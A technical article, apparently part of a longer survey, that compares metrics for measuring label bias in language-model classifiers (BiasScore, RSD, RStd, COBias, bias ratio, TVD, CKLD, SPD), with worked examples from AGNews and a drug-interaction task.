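Under BiasScore, a model is unbiased if its average score is the same for every option. Bhatt and Ivanova state that an unbiased model should meet this criterion as long as the dataset is balanced. On balanced data, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy has a BiasScore of 0, apart from sampling error, even if some classes are harder to recognise than others.

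On unbalanced data, the same kind of model can have a high BiasScore. Suppose 90% of the items in a task are "no" items, and the model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.60 on "yes" items and 0.044 on "no" items. Its overall average for "yes" is about 0.10, which matches the true share. But BiasScore weights both classes equally, so the average becomes 0.32 and the score is 0.18. Averaging within each gold label corrects for the mix of held-out examples, but not for what the model has learned about how common each label is.

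Whether this should count as bias depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the highest accuracy may welcome a lean towards the larger class, but the uniform ideal suits someone who wants to recognise members of both classes equally well. The same question arises with content-free inputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the correction by Zhao and colleagues assumes the labels should be equally likely when there is no content. But if only one message in twenty is spam, 5% is a reasonable probability of spam for an unread message.

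### How reliable is a score from 32 examples?

A BiasScore from 32 examples is noisy. If there are 16 examples of each label and p(yes) has a standard deviation of 0.30 among items with the same gold label, the model's average p(yes) has a standard error of about 0.05. The TVD counts a deviation in either direction as positive, so an unbiased model would score about 0.04 on average. Averaging over many tasks makes the mean more precise but doesn't remove this upward shift. The lowest averages that Reif and Schwartz report are around 0.05, so noise may explain part of them.

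Rare labels make the problem worse. If 5% of the items have a given label, there is a 19% chance that a random sample of 32 contains none of them. Reif and Schwartz then compute the average from the other labels' examples alone. In a task with two labels, only items with the common label would remain. A perfect classifier would put all its probability on that label and, if the formula is applied literally, receive the maximum score of 0.50.

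With 100 examples, half of each label, the standard error in the calculation above would fall to 0.03. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the bias they wanted to correct from sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 different sets of each size. Accuracy after correction was generally stable with 100 questions, and larger sets improved it only slightly. Each set contained the same number of questions from every class, which avoids the problem of missing labels.

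BiasScore depends on the prompt, even with a larger sample. Reif and Schwartz gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model five different sets of eight demonstrations for each task. The average BiasScore across tasks was 0.024 when they used the lowest-scoring set for each task and 0.119 when they used the highest-scoring set. A BiasScore therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and a comparison between two models can depend on which demonstrations the researcher chose.

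### Labels with several tokens

The formulas take p(y | x, C) as given, but it can be calculated in more than one way for a label with several tokens. Reif and Schwartz normalise for length if the labels in a task have different numbers of tokens, which directly affects BiasScore. In the customer review from the first section, "very positive" had a probability of 0.13 and "positive" 0.86. Taking the geometric mean over the two tokens of "very positive" raises the first figure to 0.36 and leaves the second unchanged, so the distribution becomes more even without any change in the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed that in other tasks the same method favours long labels with predictable endings, which would count as label bias.

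Reading only the first token can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", since both begin with the same one. Fei and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single word for every label, mostly in lower case so that the model would not split it into several tokens. But Guo and Yuan found that even a single word like "toxic" can consist of two tokens, "to" and "xic", so a program that looks for the whole word in the first token will miss correct answers.

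Rescaling the label probabilities so that they add up to one can also hide that the model was very unlikely to begin its answer with any of the labels. If a model puts 0.006 on "yes", 0.003 on "no" and the rest on other words, rescaling gives 0.67 and 0.33, which look like the probabilities of a model that moderately prefers "yes". Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that rescaling changed a related quantity, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.149 on average across five small models, five datasets and five prompts. In the most extreme case, the gap fell from 0.891 to 0.066. It would therefore be useful to report, along with BiasScore, the labels' total probability before rescaling.

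### Models that don't show their probabilities

Commercial models differ in which token probabilities they provide. *MORABLES* (2025) used the 20 most likely tokens that OpenAI provided for GPT-4o, and the answer letters were consistently among them. It found no function for retrieving the top tokens from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or several reasoning models, but *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) obtained the top 20 from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

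If a label isn't among the 20 tokens, the researcher has to estimate its probability, which must be below 0.05. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the remaining probability equally among the missing options, but gives none of them more than the least likely option on the list. This makes little difference as long as the listed options have most of the probability. But when none of the options is on the list, they all get the same probability, and a measure such as BiasScore would count the missing information as evidence that the model is unbiased.

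Another approach is to ask the model for the probability of each option. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and rescaled the values the models returned. For 13 open models, they read the probabilities from the answer token. Another ten models they compared are built for decisions and return a probability for each option without writing any text.

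Researchers can calculate BiasScore from any of these numbers, but the results may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna both through OpenAI's Decisions API, one of the ten decision systems, and as an ordinary chat model that states its probabilities. The chat model was more accurate (71.2%, compared with 68.6%), but the Decisions API's probabilities matched its own accuracy more closely. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's experiments with five small open models, the models' stated confidence on difficult exam questions was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities for the same questions. A difference in BiasScore between a model that states its probabilities and one whose token probabilities the researcher can read may therefore come from how the probabilities were obtained.

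### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading probabilities from the first token assumes that they correspond to the answer the model would write. For early chat models, this was often false. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer. On exam questions with four options, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 9.0% for Mixtral, the best of the six models. Some answers began with a word such as "Sure", and in others the model refused to answer.

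The same study shows how this can distort a measure of bias. One of its prompts for questions about political and social opinions included a formatting example that ended with "Answer: C". With this prompt, C was the most likely first letter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 85% of the time, but the model's written answers were spread more evenly. First-token probabilities would therefore have indicated a much stronger bias towards C than the written answers showed. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, the figure for C was 32.1%.

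The two readings also differed in *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), for more than half of the exam questions with Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Both models' written answers were less biased towards particular letters than their first tokens, even after the researchers applied a correction to the first-token probabilities. For Mistral 7B, where the readings differed in only 10.2% of cases, the written answers did not have this advantage.

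Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways the first token can mislead. The most likely token may not be a label, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may be a label used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". The second problem would make the model appear biased towards A. Their remedy is to begin the model's answer for it with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that the next token is very likely to be a label. Across 14 benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of first-token answers by an average of 25.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B but only 1.8 for Ministral 8B, so the size of the original problem varied greatly between models.

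In more recent experiments, the two readings mostly agree when the prompt makes the format clear. In Guo and Yuan's prompts, each demonstration gave the label directly after "Answer:". For 1,502 combinations of model, label pair and demonstrations, they compared how often each label had the higher probability with how often the model wrote it. The two shares differed by less than 0.10 in 88% of cases and by 0.30 or more in about 5%. This comparison is less strict than the one in *My Answer is C*, because the shares can match even if the labels of individual texts differ, but it is the relevant one for measuring how much a model favours a label.

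The clearest exception was LLaDA-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. With the labels "true" and "false" and demonstrations that alternated between them, it wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the texts. Its probabilities from a single round leaned slightly towards "false", if at all, and identified the correct label in 65% to 94% of cases. The bias arose while the model was producing its answer, so single-round probabilities did not reveal it. The two models that write from left to right, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, had no lasting discrepancy between their probabilities and the labels they wrote.

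Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, need a different approach. The first token they output is usually part of the reasoning, and Karmakar and Chatterjee note that its probability doesn't measure how likely the final answer is. Five of the 30 models that Chen and colleagues tested can't switch reasoning off. For the two open models among these, the researchers read the label probabilities at the start of the final answer. By then, the reasoning has often determined the label, so these probabilities may not show how close the decision was. One could instead run the model several times on each text and use the share of runs that end in each label, though this takes correspondingly more computation.

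Written answers can also mislead, because a program has to extract the label from them. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering science questions, their program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the text or the start of the last line, and counted an average of 14.2% of the answers as correct. A program that searched the same texts for phrases such as "the correct answer is" counted an average of 75.5%. If such a program misses one label more often than another, or mistakes the word "A" for an answer, its errors will look like label bias in the model.

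## Measures based on accuracy within each class

When a model's probabilities are unavailable or misleading, researchers can still measure label bias from its predicted labels. Comparing these with the gold labels gives the recall for each class, and RSD, RStd and COBias each reduce these recalls to a single number. These measures work for any model but require an annotated test set.

### Definitions

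RSD, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, comes from research on image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for classifiers that have to cope with deliberately misleading images, to check whether accuracy was similar for every class. Reif and Schwartz applied it to language models because a strong label bias will probably make a model accurate on some classes and inaccurate on others. With K classes, it is

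$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \text{acc})^2}$$

where r_k is the recall for class k and acc is the overall accuracy. Reif and Schwartz divide by accuracy to make the values easier to interpret across tasks of different difficulty. With two classes of equal size, RSD is the gap between the recalls divided by twice the accuracy. An RSD of 0.40 at 70% accuracy therefore means recalls of 0.98 and 0.42.

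RSD detects the bias of the model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every text. The model's BiasScore is only 0.05, but its recall is 1 for "yes" and 0 for the other label, so its RSD is 1. However, RSD is 0 for any model that makes no errors, no matter how much its probabilities favor one label.

RStd was designed for multiple-choice questions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, wanted to know whether models prefer particular option letters. The recall for C is the share of questions with the correct answer at C that the model gets right, and RStd is the standard deviation of these recalls around their plain mean:

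$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \bar{r})^2}$$

Zheng and colleagues decided against counting how often the model chose each letter. If most correct answers in a test are C, even a perfect model will choose C most often, but its recall for every letter will be 1.

COBias stands for "contextual oddity bias". Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, designed it to catch a model that overuses some labels at the expense of others. For each gold class, they find the wrong label that the model gives most often and call it the odd class. The single form of COBias is the average difference in recall between a class and its odd class:

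$$\mathrm{COBias}_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| r_{\text{odd}(k)} - r_k \right|$$

If the model mistakes most texts of one class for another, the class that loses them will usually have a much lower recall than the class that gains them. But the odd class can also have the lower recall of the two, and then the difference doesn't reflect how many texts it takes from the other class. Lin and You acknowledge this drawback. Their main measure, which they call simply COBias, averages the differences over all pairs of classes:

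$$\mathrm{COBias} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| r_i - r_j \right|$$

### A worked case with news stories

Lin and You had Llama-2-13B sort 5,000 stories from AGNews, a collection of news articles, into four topics.

| Gold label | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Tech | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,093 | 64 | 126 | 3 | 1,286 | 0.85 |
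| Sports | 9 | 1,247 | 14 | 0 | 1,270 | 0.98 |
| Business | 25 | 4 | 1,167 | 8 | 1,204 | 0.97 |
| Tech | 156 | 27 | 822 | 235 | 1,240 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1,283 | 1,342 | 2,129 | 246 | 5,000 | |

Overall accuracy was 74.8%, but the model recognised only 235 of the 1,240 Tech stories and labelled 822 of them Business. Lin and You then corrected the model's output by multiplying each label's probability by a fixed weight they had chosen using other stories. The corrected labels were much more evenly distributed.

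| Gold label | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Tech | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,100 | 50 | 67 | 69 | 1,286 | 0.86 |
| Sports | 16 | 1,240 | 11 | 3 | 1,270 | 0.98 |
| Business | 44 | 2 | 1,028 | 130 | 1,204 | 0.85 |
| Tech | 55 | 7 | 138 | 1,040 | 1,240 | 0.84 |
| Total | 1,215 | 1,299 | 1,244 | 1,242 | 5,000 | |

The values in the next table are calculations from these published counts.

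| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 88.2% |
| RSD | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| RStd | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| COBias, single | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| COBias | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Before correction, the squared differences between the four recalls and the accuracy of 0.748 are 0.010, 0.055, 0.049 and 0.312. Their mean is 0.106, whose square root is 0.33. Dividing this by 0.748 gives an RSD of 0.44. RStd is the undivided value, 0.33, because the mean recall is also 0.748.

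COBias averages the gaps between all six pairs of recalls, which are 0.13, 0.12, 0.66, 0.01, 0.79 and 0.78, to give 0.42. The single form uses four gaps, one between each class and its odd class. The odd class is Business for World, Sports and Tech, and World for Business, so the gaps are 0.12, 0.01, 0.78 and 0.12. Their average is lower because Tech is in only one of these four gaps but in three of the six pairs.

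The results depend heavily on the demonstrations. Over three runs with different demonstrations, Lin and You found an average recall of 48.0% for Tech and an average COBias of 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The first matrix is therefore more lopsided than one from an average run.

None of the measures shows which label the model favours, and the recalls alone can be misleading. Sports has the highest recall, but the model overuses Business, predicting it 2,129 times for 1,204 Business stories. It is therefore useful to publish the confusion matrix with any of these scores.

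### Why the measures can disagree

RStd and COBias both summarise the gaps between pairs of classes. COBias averages the gaps. RStd can be calculated by adding the squared gaps, dividing by K² and taking the square root, so it gives large gaps more weight than COBias does.

COBias gives every pair of classes the same weight, whether or not the model confuses them. The largest accuracy gap in the first matrix is between Sports and Tech, although the model labelled only 27 Tech stories as Sports and no Sports stories as Tech. COBias also ignores class size, so a class with 100 examples counts as much as one with 5,000.

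RSD depends on class size because it uses overall accuracy, which can be far from the mean recall when the classes differ in size. Lin and You give an example from DDI, a biomedical task in which the model decides which of four kinds of interaction between two drugs a text describes, if any. The correct label is Negative, meaning no interaction, in 83% of the 5,716 test examples. The next table compares Llama-2-13B with a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, again using values calculated from the published counts.

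| Measure on DDI | Llama-2-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| Mean recall | 22.7% | 42.6% |
| RStd | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| COBias | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| RSD | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| RStd divided by mean recall | 0.59 | 0.47 |

ChatGPT recognised only 17% of the Negative examples, which pulled its overall accuracy down to 21.7%, below its accuracy on each of the other four classes. Its RSD is high partly because the formula measures the spread around this low overall accuracy and then divides by it. The last row uses the definition in *RobustBench*, which divides the standard deviation by the average of the class accuracies. By that definition, Llama is the more uneven of the two. The two definitions give the same result when all classes have the same size, so researchers with unequal classes should state which one they used.

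Dividing by accuracy also makes RSD fall as accuracy rises, even if the gaps between recalls stay the same. Suppose a model's recalls on two equal classes rise from 0.70 and 0.50 to 0.95 and 0.75. COBias stays at 0.20 and RStd at 0.10, but RSD improves from 0.17 to 0.12. Yet the model's lean towards one label gets stronger, as the share of errors that fall on the weaker class rises from 63% to 83% and the criterion c from signal detection theory moves from −0.26 to −0.49.

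In *RobustBench*, image classifiers with higher accuracy under attack generally had a lower RSD, and Croce and colleagues concluded that making classifiers more robust reduces the disparities between classes. Some of the decline could come from dividing by a higher average accuracy, so we would need to compare the gaps themselves to know how much the disparities shrank.

### Absolute and relative gaps

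Whether to divide by accuracy depends on what one wants to know. Lin (2026), in *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification*, argues for relative gaps and borrows the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Recalls take the place of incomes, and the index is related to COBias by

$$G = \frac{K-1}{2K\,\bar{r}} \; \mathrm{COBias}$$

Lin divides by the mean because inequality shouldn't change if everyone gets richer by the same proportion. The index is 0.21 for the first AGNews matrix. Lin calls this low because the recall for Sports is only 1.31 times the mean, but notes that a low index doesn't mean the classes are balanced.

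In another of Lin's examples, Llama-2-70B had recalls of 0, 0.87, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20 on the five DDI classes. RStd is 0.33, the same as for AGNews, and COBias is slightly lower (0.38 compared with 0.42), but the Gini index is more than three times as high (0.67 compared with 0.21). The absolute gaps are similar in the two tasks, but the model does well on only one of the five classes in DDI, compared with three of the four in AGNews. A relative measure like the Gini index is useful for detecting when a model's success is concentrated in so few classes. It's less useful to someone who needs the Tech stories in AGNews, because the index is low there even though the model misses four fifths of them.

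COBias and RSD also depend on the number of classes, K. If a model gives every text the same label, recall is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. COBias is then 2/K, which is 1 with two classes, 0.50 with four and 0.14 with 14. If the classes are equal in size, RSD rises from 1 to 1.73 to 3.61 in the same three cases. A COBias of 0.14 on a task with 14 classes could therefore come from a model that gives every text the same label.

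The same dilution occurs in less extreme cases. Lin and You also tested Llama-2-13B on classifying encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. Recall for the weakest class, Nature, averaged 44.2%, slightly below the 48.0% average for Tech in AGNews, yet COBias was only 0.16, compared with 0.28 for AGNews. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (Lin, Wang and You, 2025) reports a result for the same model and task in which overall accuracy was 88% but recall for Nature was 28%. The lowest recall is therefore worth reporting alongside the average gap.

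Small test sets inflate all of these scores. Suppose a model has a true recall of 60% on each of ten classes, and the test set contains 30 examples per class. Chance differences between the measured recalls would produce an RSD of about 0.14 on average. Such a test set has 300 examples, the minimum that Reif and Schwartz required for a task.

### When a class is simply harder

The main objection to measuring label bias through recall is that a model may do badly on a class because the class is hard to recognise. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that image classifiers were less accurate on some classes than on others even when trained on equal numbers of images per class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the classifiers were least accurate on cats and dogs. One network correctly classified 83.7% of the cats, compared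 with 92.9% of all images. The pattern was nearly the same in every network design, so Benz and colleagues attribute it to the images, specifically to the features that cats and dogs share.

All three measures can rise when some classes are harder than others, even if the model uses every label as often as it should. Suppose there are 100 stories each about sports, business and technology. The model labels 98 of the sports stories correctly, one Business and one Tech. It labels 80 of the business stories correctly, 19 Tech and one Sports. It labels 80 of the technology stories correctly, 19 Business and one Sports. The model predicts each label 100 times, but RSD is 0.10, RStd is 0.08 and COBias is 0.12.

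Conversely, equal recalls can hide a preference. A classifier may have to overuse the label of a hard class to recognise that class as often as an easy one. In an extreme case, Benz and colleagues gave errors on cats 100 times the normal weight in training, which raised recall for cats to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy to 60.9%.

RStd largely avoids the objection in its original use. Zheng and colleagues assume that correct answers are placed at random, so questions with the answer at C should be about as hard as those with the answer at A. When they shuffled the options, the bias they measured did not change noticeably. But this argument only covers option letters. If someone calculates RStd for news topics, differences in difficulty affect it just as they affect RSD and COBias, so further evidence is needed to separate difficulty from preference.

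#### The direction of errors

If two classes are hard to tell apart and the model favours neither, errors should occur in both directions. Benz and colleagues found this pattern for most pairs of similar classes, including cats and dogs. In the first AGNews matrix, by contrast, the model labelled 822 Tech stories as Business but only 8 Business stories as Tech. After the correction, the numbers were 138 and 130, as expected for two overlapping topics. The remaining unevenness comes mostly from Sports, which is easier to recognise than the other three classes.

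The correction's fixed weights change how readily the model uses each label, but they can't improve its ability to distinguish topics. After the correction, the model labelled 805 more Tech stories correctly and 139 fewer Business stories, so its original probabilities must already have separated most of the Tech stories from the Business ones.

Signal detection theory can show the same thing one class at a time. If labelling a Tech story correctly counts as a hit and labelling any other story Tech counts as a false alarm, Dong and colleagues' formulas give a d′ of 1.9 and a c of 1.8 before the correction. For Sports, d′ is 4.0 and c is −0.1. The model was worse at distinguishing Tech from other topics than it was for Sports, but it was also strongly biased against the Tech label. These figures are rough because the calculation treats the three other topics as a single class with one bell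 curve.

The matrix for Llama-2-13B on the drug task shows a more extreme case. The model correctly labelled 41% of the Mechanism examples but only 9% of the Effect examples. It also labelled 32% of the Negative examples Mechanism and 9% of them Effect. Because it used each label at a similar rate whether or not the label was correct, the difference in recall mostly reflects how often it gave each label rather than how hard each class is.

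One-sided errors still don't prove that a preference is independent of the text. A story about a technology company's profits could reasonably be labeled Business or Tech. If the annotators labeled such stories Tech and the model consistently labeled them Business, the confusion matrix would show one-sided errors because the annotators and the model applied the categories differently.

#### Rankings and corrected accuracy

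If a model gives probabilities or confidence ratings, how these scores rank the items can show why recall is low. In Laubrock's test with German chat messages, all four commercial models had very low recall on the AI messages. Three of them still ranked the messages at or above chance, so moving the threshold could help. The fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt. This is below the chance level of 0.5, so moving the threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

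Checking whether accuracy improves once the bias is removed serves a similar purpose. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied their correction to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its accuracy on yes–no questions about short stories rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. A preference for one answer therefore caused most of its errors. On humanities exam questions, the correction nearly halved the TVD of the model's answers, from 0.125 to 0.064, but accuracy fell slightly, from 52.5% to 51.8%. Most of the errors on the humanities questions must have had another cause, such as a lack of knowledge.

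#### Content-free inputs

A content-free input has no true topic, so it can't be a hard example of one. If a model puts much more probability on Business than on Tech when random words replace the story, it has a preference that difficulty can't explain. If it splits the probability evenly, difficulty becomes a more likely explanation for low recall on Tech. The random words should come from the news stories as well as from general English, because Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J's preference for "hate" appeared only with words from the tweets.

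A model's preference on content-free inputs doesn't always match its preference on real texts. Bhatt and Ivanova used Llama 3.1's probabilities for inputs such as "N/A" to correct its answers to science and technology exam questions. If the model had the same preference on the real questions, the correction should have made its answers more even. Instead, the TVD rose from 0.146 to 0.516 and accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Content-free inputs are therefore weak evidence unless the preference they reveal matches the direction of the errors on real texts.

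#### Changing the label names

Another test is to keep the texts and change the label names. In the entailment task that Bhatt and Ivanova used, 1 stood for entailment and 2 for contradiction. One could swap the two codes and run the task again. If the model then has low recall on entailment, it is biased against answering 2. If it still has low recall on contradiction, the digit is not the cause. Contradiction may be hard to recognise, or the model may be biased towards entailment whatever its code.

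Testing the effect of label words requires keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Guo and Yuan point out that earlier research changed label words only along with the whole prompt template, which makes it impossible to tell what caused a change in the results. In their own experiments, they kept the template fixed and gave the model equal numbers of demonstrations for each label.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 preferred certain letters or certain positions in the list of options. When they assigned the letters to the positions in random order, RStd on a broad set of exam questions hardly changed (0.051, compared with 0.055 originally). When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer, RStd fell to 0.010, while accuracy changed only from 67.2% to 66.7%. For this model, the letters caused most of the unevenness. But for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter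 versions of Llama 2, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three benchmarks.

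## Measures based on how often each label is predicted

Recall can differ between classes because the model prefers some labels or because some classes are harder to recognise. Comparing how often the model predicts each label with how often that label is the right answer partly separates these two causes. In the earlier example of 300 stories, some topics were harder but the model used each label 100 times, so all the measures in this section indicate no bias.

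These measures also need only the number of texts with each gold label, whereas recall needs the gold label of every text. If the designers of a test spread the correct answers evenly over four letters, a researcher who knows this can compute the measures without the answer key.

### The bias ratio

Let p_i be the share of texts with gold label i and q_i the share of texts that the model gives this label. Their quotient shows how far the model overuses or underuses the label:

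$$\text{bias ratio}_i = \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The term comes from *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), which compared the labels that four commercial models gave to Bengali social media comments with human labels. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the label at the right rate. Llama-2-13B had the following ratios when it sorted AGNews stories into four topics.

| Label | Gold | Predicted | Bias ratio | Predicted after correction | Bias ratio after correction |
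|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,286 | 1,283 | 1.00 | 1,215 | 0.94 |
| Sports | 1,270 | 1,342 | 1.06 | 1,299 | 1.02 |
| Business | 1,204 | 2,129 | 1.77 | 1,244 | 1.03 |
| Tech | 1,240 | 246 | 0.20 | 1,242 | 1.00 |

Unlike RSD or COBias, the ratios show which label the model favours. Each ratio equals the label's recall divided by its precision, because both have the number of correct predictions as their numerator, so a reader can calculate it from any results that include both. A model overuses a label exactly when recall for that label is higher than precision. Before the correction, Business had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.55, which gives a ratio of about 1.77.

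Pramanik and colleagues average the four models' counts for a label and divide by the human count, which can hide opposite errors. Human annotators labelled 90 of 500 comments negative. Claude labelled 231 negative, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each labelled between 19 and 29 negative. The average is 75.5, so the bias ratio is 0.84, which suggests mild underuse of the label. But Claude's ratio is 2.57, and the other three models' ratios are between 0.21 and 0.32. It's better to calculate the ratio for each model separately, as Pramanik and colleagues also do.

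### Summing up the labels: TVD and CKLD

Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as the total variation distance (TVD) between the distribution of gold labels and the distribution of the model's answers. Their test sets had classes of equal size, but the formula works for any gold distribution.

In the AGNews case, the model labeled 72 too many stories Sports and 925 too many Business. This surplus of 997 out of 5,000 predictions gave a TVD of 0.20. The model made 1,258 errors, so the surplus was 79% of them, and the other 21% canceled out in the label totals. After the correction, the surplus fell to 71 predictions and the TVD to 0.014. The model still made 592 errors, but the surplus was only 12% of them. This percentage is useful alongside the TVD because it measures how one-sided the errors are, regardless of their number.

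CKLD, or Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence, comes from Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*. They designed it for multiple-choice questions, where the labels are option letters:

$$\mathrm{CKLD} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each term is positive for a label that the model underuses and negative for one that it overuses. For AGNews, Tech contributes 0.401, World 0.001, Sports −0.014 and Business −0.137, which add up to 0.25 nats. Choi and colleagues prove that the sum reaches its minimum of 0 only when every predicted share equals the gold share.

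TVD and CKLD can rank models differently because CKLD gives more weight to severely underpredicting a single label. Suppose there are four labels, each correct for 25% of the texts, and two models that both predict one label for 45% of the texts. The first model predicts a second label for only 5% of the texts and the other two for 25% each, which gives a CKLD of 0.26. The second model predicts each of the other three labels for about 18% of the texts, which gives a CKLD of 0.09. TVD is 0.20 for both models.

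Small values of CKLD need careful interpretation because, when the predicted shares are close to the gold shares, CKLD grows roughly with the square of the differences. Doubling every difference therefore roughly quadruples CKLD. The AGNews correction reduced the TVD by a factor of 14 but reduced CKLD by a factor of about 400, from 0.25 to 0.0006.

A small change in CKLD can therefore be a large percentage change. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of reducing bias on three small models and four sets of questions. On average, the methods left RStd unchanged or lowered it by up to 24%, but they raised CKLD by 43% to 93%. These are averages of percentage changes, so a few cases where CKLD started near 0 could account for much of the increase. Without the original values, such an average is weak evidence that label shares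 got worse.

### When the model never predicts a label

CKLD is infinite if a label is correct for some texts but the model never predicts it, because q_i is then 0 and the logarithm of p_i/q_i is infinite. This would happen for the Llama 3.1 model that never answered 2 in Bhatt and Ivanova's entailment task, whereas the model's TVD was 0.333 on one of the two datasets, which had 6,000 questions.

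An infinite value makes sense when this divergence is used in the usual way, with q as a forecast and p as what happens, because a forecast that gives no probability to an event that then occurs has failed completely. But a classifier's label counts aren't a forecast, and never using a label differs little in practice from using it once. If Llama had answered 2 once and split its other answers evenly between the two remaining codes, CKLD would have been 2.26. With 60 such answers, 1% of the total, CKLD would have been 0.91, while TVD would only have changed from 0.333 to 0.323.

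Researchers can keep CKLD finite by adding half a prediction to each label's count, but the result depends on the size of the test set. For a model that never uses one of three equally common labels and splits its answers evenly between the other two, CKLD becomes 2.49 with 6,000 questions and 1.73 with 600. Swapping p and q in the formula also prevents the infinite value in this case, but produces a different measure, whose value for AGNews is 0.18 instead of 0.25. If a model might never use some label, TVD is the safer choice, reported with the name of any label that is missing.

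### Questions with several right answers

Some tasks allow more than one label per text, such as marking every kind of toxic content in a post. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 such questions. Here, p_i is the share of questions for which label i is one of the right answers, and q_i is the share for which the model selects it. These shares add up to the average number of answers per question instead of 1, so CKLD no longer works. If each of four labels is correct for half of the questions and a model selects each one for 60% of them, the formula gives −0.36, below its usual minimum of 0.

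Xu and colleagues therefore use selection probability divergence (SPD):

$$\mathrm{SPD} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (b_i - 1) \ln b_i$$

where b_i is the bias ratio of label i, q_i divided by p_i. Both factors are negative if the model underuses the label and positive if it overuses it, so no term can be below 0, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. SPD is 0 only when all the shares match. It becomes infinite if the model never selects a label that is sometimes correct, or selects one that never is.

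Xu and colleagues wanted to detect labels that a model avoids even when they are correct. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, wrongly selected A only 27 times for every 100 times it wrongly left A out. But the formula penalizes overuse more than underuse. Selecting a label twice as often as it is correct adds 0.69, while selecting it half as often adds 0.35. The formula also weights rare labels heavily. A label that is correct for 2% of the questions and selected for 10% adds 6.4, whereas one correct for 50% and selected for 42% adds only 0.03, although both gaps are 8 points.

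A model can also have a high SPD without preferring any label, by selecting too few answers. Questions had about 3.6 right answers on average, and Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.12 too few labels per question. If it had underused 15 labels in equal proportion, this shortfall alone would have produced an SPD of about 1.7. Its actual SPD was 1.81, so it may have had hardly any preference among the labels. Gemini 2.5, which selected almost exactly the right number of labels on average, scored 0.12, and non-expert humans scored 1.46.

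### Equal recalls or matching label shares

Measures based on counts and measures based on recall can contradict each other when classes are unequal in size. Suppose 90 texts have the gold label A and 10 have the gold label B. One classifier mislabels five A texts as B and five B texts as A. It predicts each label as often as it occurs, but its recall is 0.94 on A and 0.50 on B. Another classifier has a recall of 0.80 on both classes, but it predicts B 26 times.

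| | Five errors each way | Recall of 0.80 on both |
|---|---|---|
| A texts labelled A / B | 85 / 5 | 72 / 18 |
| B texts labelled A / B | 5 / 5 | 2 / 8 |
| Times A is predicted | 90 | 74 |
| Recall on A | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Recall on B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| TVD of predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| CKLD | 0 | 0.08 |
| COBias | 0.44 | 0 |

TVD and CKLD find no bias in the classifier with five errors each way, while COBias finds none in the one with equal recalls.

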